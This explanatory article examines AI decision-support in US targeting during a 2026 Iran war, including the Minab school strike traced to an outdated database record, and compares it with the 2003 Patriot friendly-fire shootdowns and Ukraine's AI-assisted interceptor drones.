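The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that gathers intelligence on one screen, helps staff pick targets and matches each target with a weapon. One of the first day's targets was a primary school in the southern town of Minab. US records listed the school as a military site, and two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

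Ukrainian investigators think that software on board the Zaporizhzhia drone chose what to hit. In Iran people approved the targets and ordered the launches, so there was a person in the loop. Software could still affect the outcome earlier, through what those people saw and how long they had to look at it. (It is disputed whether US weapons rules cover such software at all.)

### From sensor feed to strike order

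The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir then became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by one satellite company's technology chief that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's pictures. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

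Suppose a drone films a missile launcher leaving a shed. Maven handles it in six steps:

1. Combine: drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents arrive in different formats, and Maven puts them on one map. Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Detect: an image-recognition program finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it.
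3. Validate: a person confirms or corrects the label.
4. Match: software proposes aircraft or other units that could strike the launcher and ranks them. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. Task: the user picks one and sends the order from the same screen.
6. Watch: the sensors show what happened. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system can also go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

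The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving the data between them by hand.

The third step exists because image recognition makes mistakes. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that the system as a whole has improved greatly since 2024, but nobody has published newer accuracy figures.

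Intelligence staff enter fixed sites, such as a naval headquarters, in a database years before any war, so software doesn't have to find them in an image and nobody has to confirm the detection. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders describe such sites as "deliberate" targets. They come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers can examine. Maven starts from a written record for these targets. If the record is wrong, the software will still find a suitable missile for the building.

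### What the language model adds

Since late 2024 Maven has used Claude, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) made by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, where few models were available. An analyst can use a language model to question Maven in plain English, summarise documents, suggest possible courses of action and search thousands of image detections for patterns over time.

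An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said anonymously that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, a task that once took ten hours would take 12 minutes. Both figures are the official's estimates, and no published measurement supports them.

Sources disagree on whether AI proposed the targets in Iran or only helped people process them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the broadest claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account from inside the military, based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

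| Source | Reported role of the software |
|---|---|
| The Decoder | Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day |
| Air Force Times | Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications; the software generated hundreds of coordinates |
| Klare | Commanders can have Maven and Claude generate target lists by type and rank them |
| Albergotti | Claude scans and summarises documents; Maven can suggest targets |
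| Los Angeles Times | The Minab site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as suggesting a target. A program might find a new target by spotting an unknown launcher in a satellite image, or it might rank 5,000 stored sites and put 1,000 at the top, all of them already entered by people. Ranking stored sites is the better description for fixed installations, and it fits what the officials said about Minab. Nobody outside the military has seen what users asked Claude or what it answered, so its exact share in the work remains unknown.

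### How long a reviewer had

One thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers can work on different targets at the same time, so each target can get more than 86 seconds of review. The time available for each depends on how many reviewers there are and when they start.

| Reviewers | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| One, working for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
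| Twenty, split into two 12-hour shifts | 14 minutes |
| Twenty, all working for 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Twenty, all working for the 48 hours before the attack | 58 minutes |
| 2,000, all working for 24 hours | 48 hours |

If three people must look at each target in turn, each of them gets a third of the time.

The figures of 20 and 2,000 come from a comparison that advocates of Maven often cite. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology assessed the system's use in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity gains. But the comparison relies on an exercise, in which mistakes caused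 by outdated records don't kill anyone, and the passage that CSIS quotes doesn't give an error rate for either cell.

It is unclear how many people reviewed the targets in Iran. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but the sources knew of no request for a closer check at Minab. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that preparing lists of proposed targets, which took staff hours in past conflicts, had largely been cut to several minutes. That work includes judging how each target fits the operation's aims, but it is separate from checking whether the record identifies the target correctly.

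The number of targets prepared beforehand is also secret. Most of the targets hit on the first day were probably among them, since headquarters, air defences and naval bases stay in place for years. By the White House's count, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They hit roughly three times that many on the first day, which planners could manage only with a list made in advance.

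Reviewers have far more than 29 minutes when targets are prepared in advance, but the record can go out of date in the meantime. A site that an analyst examined for a week in 2012 could have had a different use by 2026.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a base of the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018, commercially available images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

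Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. School staff in Minab then telephoned parents to collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). One father took his ten-year-old son home and offered two young relatives a lift, but they told him their own father was coming. The first father heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

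Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths, quotes a teacher who was in the yard with her preschool class around 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. The second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion and that the second missile struck there.

Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths, but on 9 April the county prosecutor reduced the official figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and the unborn child of a woman six months pregnant. Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, none older than 13, and puts the maximum at 168. Some reports give more than 170. The lower figures are the most reliable because they rest on names and the prosecutor had no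 obvious reason to understate the deaths. Many bodies were so badly damaged that only DNA tests could identify them, which helps explain why the first counts were wrong. At least 95 people were injured.

### How the old record survived

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the database continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who developed targets didn't know.

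That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times over the years without updating its entry.

The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Its age alone can't explain the error, because an image from 2019 would have shown the dividing wall and probably the playground. Either nobody looked at the image closely, or whoever did had no reason to doubt the label.

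Several later checks might have caught the mistake:

- Target vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command requested it.
- No-strike lists name schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date, and that cuts to the office had stopped the work of updating it.
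- Specialists in civilian harm had routinely reviewed planned strikes in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut those teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them saw the Minab site, partly because commanders had left them out of the planning.

Officials couldn't tell the Los Angeles Times whether a civilian-harm review would have prompted questions about the site. Such a review would at least have involved mapping the civilians living and working nearby, which no other step necessarily involved.

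### Nine months without a report

Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that, within days of the strike, military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. On 13 March Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

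The military also has a standard procedure for examining its strikes, called battle damage assessment, which stalled in this case. CNN reported in July that two of the three phases were complete and that nobody had authorised the last. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) repeated the story. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the subject, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also carried CNN's report of a delay.

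In September a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This indicates that the missiles hit where people had aimed them, rather than missing the base next door because of a fault in the weapon. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

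By then, officials had been describing the Pentagon's own report as nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait until after the elections. The report was still secret in late November, after the elections, according to Lebanon 24's summary of an article in The Atlantic. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the school strike. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in less than a month.

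Congress may force the report's publication. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand it over within 30 days of its completion, and a Senate draft has a similar aim. Under the House wording, the 30 days would never start if the report were left unfinished.

Until the report is published, most public information about the American side comes from anonymous officials. They agree about the outdated record but agree less about why nobody caught it.

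### Old data, haste or AI

In the first days after the strike, critics blamed AI, but people close to the military soon pointed to human error. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the strike almost certainly used coordinates supplied in advance. All these judgements date from the first weeks, before the investigators had talked.

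Later accounts emphasize haste more. The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which shortened the time for settling the target list. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets had displayed repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". If that is correct, the military chose not to use a working safeguard against this exact mistake.

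Officials in the Pentagon's investigation also told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent information. The officials could not say why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

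The two accounts of the warnings are hard to reconcile. In one, the software raised alerts that people ignored, while in the other, people were waiting for alerts that never came. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the program where analysts maintain target records, and staff working later in Maven assumed someone had already dealt with them, but the published reports don't settle the question.

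People had labeled the school a naval base years earlier, and no public evidence suggests that a model misidentified it from an image. Software probably helped move the site from a long list to the first day's list. That ranking may have been reasonable for a real Revolutionary Guard naval facility, the kind of target Central Command most wanted to hit. The best-supported complaint about AI is that people trusted the system to do a check it did not do, which is partly a fault in training and in how the military introduced the software.

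The error originated in the outdated record. Haste alone would not have put a primary school on a target list, but it removed chances to correct the record and, if the CNN account is accurate, contributed directly to the error. A slower campaign might still have hit the school, because several reviews in earlier years, done without time pressure, had failed to correct the record.

Selecting more targets in a day leads to more mistakes, even if each target gets the same care. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. If 1 percent of stored records are dangerously out of date, a day with 100 targets includes one of them on average, and a day with 1,000 includes ten. To keep the number of such mistakes from growing, the military would have needed to cut the share of outdated records to a tenth, but it had cut the staff who might have improved the records.

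### Could software have caught it?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, and that an internet search could have prevented it. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Image software can also compare two satellite photographs of a site and mark what has changed, and it should detect a new wall with its own entrance. CSIS argues more broadly that Maven gives people more time to think about data because they no longer spend their day collecting it, and that a single map can show civilians as well as enemy forces. It claims that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. That may be true when commanders use the saved time for checking, but in Iran they seem to have used much of it to strike more targets.

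Some targeting specialists now propose a program that would compare every entry in the target database with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, according to The Decoder. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies.

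A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much staff time such a check would take. If 100 of 10,000 stored targets are out of date, and the program flags 90 percent of the outdated records and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the good ones, it would produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Twenty reviewers spending 29 minutes on each warning could get through all 585 in about 14 hours. That is manageable in peacetime, but on the eve of a war staff would have other urgent work, and because about five out of six warnings would be false, they would be tempted to dismiss them.

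The check would also miss ten bad records. Public maps have gaps, especially in closed countries, and an enemy who knew about the check could register a false school on top of a missile store. A warning can therefore only be a reason for a person to look again, and a target without one isn't necessarily safe to attack. Staff who already expected Maven to flag stale data may well forget these limits once it does.

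An analyst had found the school in Minab in 2019 without any of these tools, but the finding went into a system that the targeting staff didn't use. A better detector would fail in the same way unless its results reached the official record or blocked the strike until someone had resolved them. Linking the databases therefore seems more urgent than adding AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

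### Why the people in the loop did not stop it

A target for a US strike normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each of these six groups independently caught half of the wrong targets it saw, one in 64 would get through. This is the usual reason for having several people check a decision, and the reasoning holds when they can make different mistakes.

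In Minab the reviewers apparently all worked from the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard's navy can confirm that attacking a naval facility is lawful. A commander can confirm that the attack fits the campaign's aims, and a launch crew can confirm that it has entered the right coordinates. Each of them may do the job properly and the school is still hit. Adding a seventh reviewer, or giving each reviewer two hours instead of 29 minutes, would change very little unless someone looked at something other than that record.

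Researchers worry about a related problem, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it. Klare quotes an expert at the think tank Chatham House who fears that approval could become a formality. That may have happened in Iran, but the error could have happened without it, because a sceptical reviewer with no other source of information would probably have approved the site too.

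The last human decision was the order to launch, or possibly a later one if the crew could still have diverted the missiles. But the last person publicly known to have looked at the site and recognised a school did so in 2019. Someone could have checked again with a recent satellite picture or a live drone feed, which on a school morning would have shown children in the yard. No published account mentions such a check.

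### Who controls the model

While the military was using Claude in Iran, its maker, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how it could be used. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated their 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop those limits and permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

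The courts have split over the designations. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

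The government's worry is understandable, because an army can't easily plan a war around software that its supplier might change or withdraw over a disagreement about the war. Anthropic's position is understandable too. Once Claude is running on a classified network, the company probably can't see what officers ask it to do, so it has to set its limits beforehand, in the contract or in the model's training.

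Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have protected the school in Minab. A person approved the strike, so it did not involve a fully autonomous weapon, and neither prohibition covers ranking targets or summarising files for an officer. A supplier's refusal may also only delay the military's use of AI until a replacement is installed. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, and Palantir says its software can work with any model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that switching was slow because the department had relied on a single supplier, and said it would never do so again.

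## Automated air defence and the Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Armies first let software decide when to fire in air defence, long before they had image recognition or language models. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. The investigations describe in unusual detail how a trained crew can fail to stop an automatic weapon even when it has the power to do so.

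### Why air defence came first

A ballistic missile flying at 1,500 metres per second covers 90 kilometres in a minute. If the radar takes 15 of those 60 seconds to establish the missile's path, and the interceptor takes 20 to reach the missile, the crew has 25 seconds to decide whether to fire (these figures are invented). If five missiles arrive together, the crew has five seconds for each.

Slower weapons can leave even less time if the defender sees them late. Russia's new jet-powered drones have cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026).

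The United States has had automatic defences for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun on warships, the Navy's Aegis combat system and Patriot among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human. When they operate this way, they fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, even if a crew is watching.

### How Patriot classified a track

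A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar follows each moving object as a "track", a series of positions that gives the object's speed, height and direction. Software compares the track with stored criteria for aircraft, ballistic missiles, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar's transmissions) and other threats.

The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either.

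A simplified rule might label a track an anti-radiation missile if it is fast, descending, heading for the radar and not sending a transponder reply. A friendly jet with a broken transponder meets all four conditions when it comes in to land at an airfield behind the battery.

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification criteria by hand, whereas the object detectors in newer drones use machine learning. Investigators could therefore identify the criteria that were too broad, which is much harder with a neural network. The difference mattered little to the crew, who saw a label on a screen and had to decide whether to believe it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that the automation rested on assumptions that no longer applied in Iraq, and that the soldiers were in no position to question their sensors. Both problems can also occur with a learned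 classifier.

Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence how the software reaches a decision.

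A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, but many fly at the altitudes Patriot covers. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews to leave automatic mode off, but they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came out of it confident in the system.

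### The British Tornado

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, Kuwaiti time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 5,500 metres, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

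The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry:

| Area | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft |
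| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit |
| The battery's IFF | It could ask the encrypted question (Mode 4), but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1 |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice on false alarms |
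| Airspace | Planners had not taken the position of the Patriot batteries into account when they set the return route |

Some of these causes mattered more than others. The board concluded that one encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado too, because its path was changing and the software would have relabelled it. The missing Mode 1 codes are a weaker explanation, because if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

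A delay would also have been risky for the crew, because if the label had been right, the missile would have been heading for their own radar.

US Central Command's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

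### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. Some units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot missiles shot him down near Karbala, in central Iraq. There are two accounts of how it happened.

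The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at them. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two launches.

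In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference in the radar first caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the false missile's predicted position, it switched on its seeker, found no missile, and locked onto the F/A-18 that happened to be there.

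Hawley explains how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster ballistic missile, which the official summary does not. He took part in the Army's later review, but he wrote this account 13 years after the event. He also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements can be true if the command rejected the board's advice.

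If Hawley is right, the person whose order released the missile did not intend to fire. The standby procedure worked only as long as everyone remembered that the software was in automatic mode. After launch, an operator still had one last chance to abort the interceptor. The Army board thought there was enough evidence to do so, but Hawley calls that judgment hindsight.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

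The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable.

The board found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The software and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but most of what flew over Iraq was friendly. In another incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

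Over 30 days, there were about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy missiles. The board rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights per missile, though the ratio is closer to 4,600.

*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly jets. The system and its crews were therefore wrong in 18 percent of engagements, but in about 0.005 percent of the 41,000 flights.

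Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. The reliability of an alarm depends on how common the real threat is as well as on how often the system makes a mistake:

friendly share of engagements = (F × e) / (F × e + M × d)

F is the number of friendly flights, and e is the share of them that the system wrongly engages. M is the number of enemy missiles, and d is the share of them that the system engages. In Iraq, d was 1. The first row below uses the real numbers, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

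| Friendly flights | Enemy missiles | Rate of wrong engagements | Friendly aircraft engaged | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 205,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 41,000 | 900 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 0.2% |

An error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent for most software, but here it would have meant losing 41 aircraft. In the last row, the same two jets are lost, but the system has also engaged 900 missiles. Commanders might accept losing two jets in an attack of that size, which is the kind the designers of the automatic mode had in mind.

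The number of flights understates the difficulty of the task, because a single flight could pass several batteries. The board puts the number of possible observations in the millions. If each of 60 batteries had detected every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations and one wrong engagement per 1.2 million. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without an error.

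All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. The public record shows only one case of a Patriot crew firing on a supposed "anti-radiation missile", and that target was the Tornado, whose crew was killed. Nobody could have known this on the second or third night of the war, and narrower criteria might have missed a real missile. But planners had intelligence on Iraq's weapons, and the British board thought they should have used it to set the criteria.

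### Trust in the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called an unwarranted trust in automation.

The laboratory found plenty of automation bias but put little of the blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. According to its explanation in Armed Forces Journal, designers had years earlier automated every function they could and left people to watch for mistakes, a job people do badly. The Army then trained crews to memorise drills, and its personnel system moved them on before they became experts. The laboratory concluded that an untrained crew can make an automated weapon fully automatic in practice.

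Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a stake in the diagnosis being right. But the British board also criticised the training, and the Army's own inquiry complained of a "blind faith in technology".

It is less clear that more sceptical crews would have saved the three men. The battery that shot down the Tornado had asked for identification and received no answer, and it had no direct link to anyone with a fuller picture of the airspace. Doubt would have given the crew a reason to wait, which would probably have been enough, but it would not have told them what the object was. In the F/A-18's case, comparing reports made things worse. Two batteries that suffer the same interference, or apply the same criteria, can easily make the same mistake. The reviewers who all read the same outdated record of the school in Minab had a similar problem.

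Organisations can also use similar technology differently. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) contrast the Army's bias towards the system in Patriot with the Navy's bias towards the human in Aegis. They warn that the Navy's approach can fail too, especially under stress.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which carries the Aegis combat system, fired two missiles at F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, and its two crew members ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports the Navy investigation's finding that the ship's team believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The team also believed that identification friend or foe (IFF) and the data link were working, although both had been failing for weeks. Even after someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the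 officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain. Neither account attributes the launches to an automatic mode. Keeping the decision with people did not fix the identification and communication problems that the Defense Science Board had described almost 20 years earlier.

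### What changed after 2003

The quickest and bluntest change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for approval. Iraq launched no more of them, so nobody found out what effect the delay would have had. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

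The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to approve each engagement. Crews had tried to use standby for the same purpose, but preparing a launcher on standby risked firing it. The Army also included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But courses did not become much longer, and Hawley reports that similar errors still appeared in tests of new software, mainly when events departed from the script.

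The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving Patriot's operators more control. Safe corridors work even if the transponder, the data link and the software all fail, provided the crews know where the corridors are.

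Hawley still supports automatic operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who distrust the system could be too slow to stop the missiles.

### Interceptor drones over Ukraine

Russia launched more than 200 Shahed-type attack drones a day at Ukraine from February to April 2026, according to The Insider. A Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars, so Ukraine has turned to small drones that chase and destroy other drones. The BBC's *From AI to interceptors, Ukraine is trying to drone-proof its skies* reports that one of them, the P1-SUN, is 3D-printed, flies at more than 300 kilometres per hour and costs about $1,000, compared with $50,000 for a Shahed.

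Ukraine's air force told the BBC that interceptors destroyed more than 30,000 Russian drones in March. Most cannot have been Shaheds, since 200 Shaheds a day would total only about 6,200 for the month. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the BBC's production figure of just over 1,000 interceptors a day, because nearly every interceptor would have had to hit a drone. Ukraine may have been building more interceptors than that, or the air force's count may be too high.

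AI was involved in only a small share of these interceptions. SkyFall, which makes the P1-SUN, said its drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds between November and June, among thousands of interceptions overall (Varenikova, 2026, *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*). The company trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions.

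Varenikova watched a test against a replica Shahed drone. The software detected the drone long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the screen. The pilot flew closer until the drone's shape was clear, ordered the interceptor to follow it, and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, the pilot pressed a button to attack. This is target lock with an extra confirmation at the end, so the last human decision comes seconds before impact.

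Another system moves that decision much earlier. In June, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a technology that automates 95 percent of an interception and had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. According to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, the operator picks a target and orders the strike, and the system then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and locks on by itself. If the Shahed is ten kilometres away, an interceptor flying at 300 kilometres per hour needs about two minutes to reach it. Fedorov did not explain what the 95 percent measures. The remaining 5 percent includes choosing the target and ordering the strike, the decisions that matter most to critics of autonomous weapons.

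Developers want to reduce the pilot's role further because pilots are scarcer than drones. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, but training enough skilled pilots is harder, and its current pilots are on duty around the clock. A pilot can now fly only one mission at a time but might eventually supervise several. SkyFall is also testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. Faster targets are another reason to automate, and more than a dozen AI-driven anti-aircraft gun turrets already stand near Kyiv, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

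### Targets with nobody on board

A Shahed drone has no one on board, so software that correctly identifies one doesn't have to judge whether a person is a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender, which are the judgements critics most doubt it can make. Letting the drone through may also kill someone on the ground. The case for automation is therefore much stronger for shooting down Shaheds than for drones that hunt soldiers or trucks.

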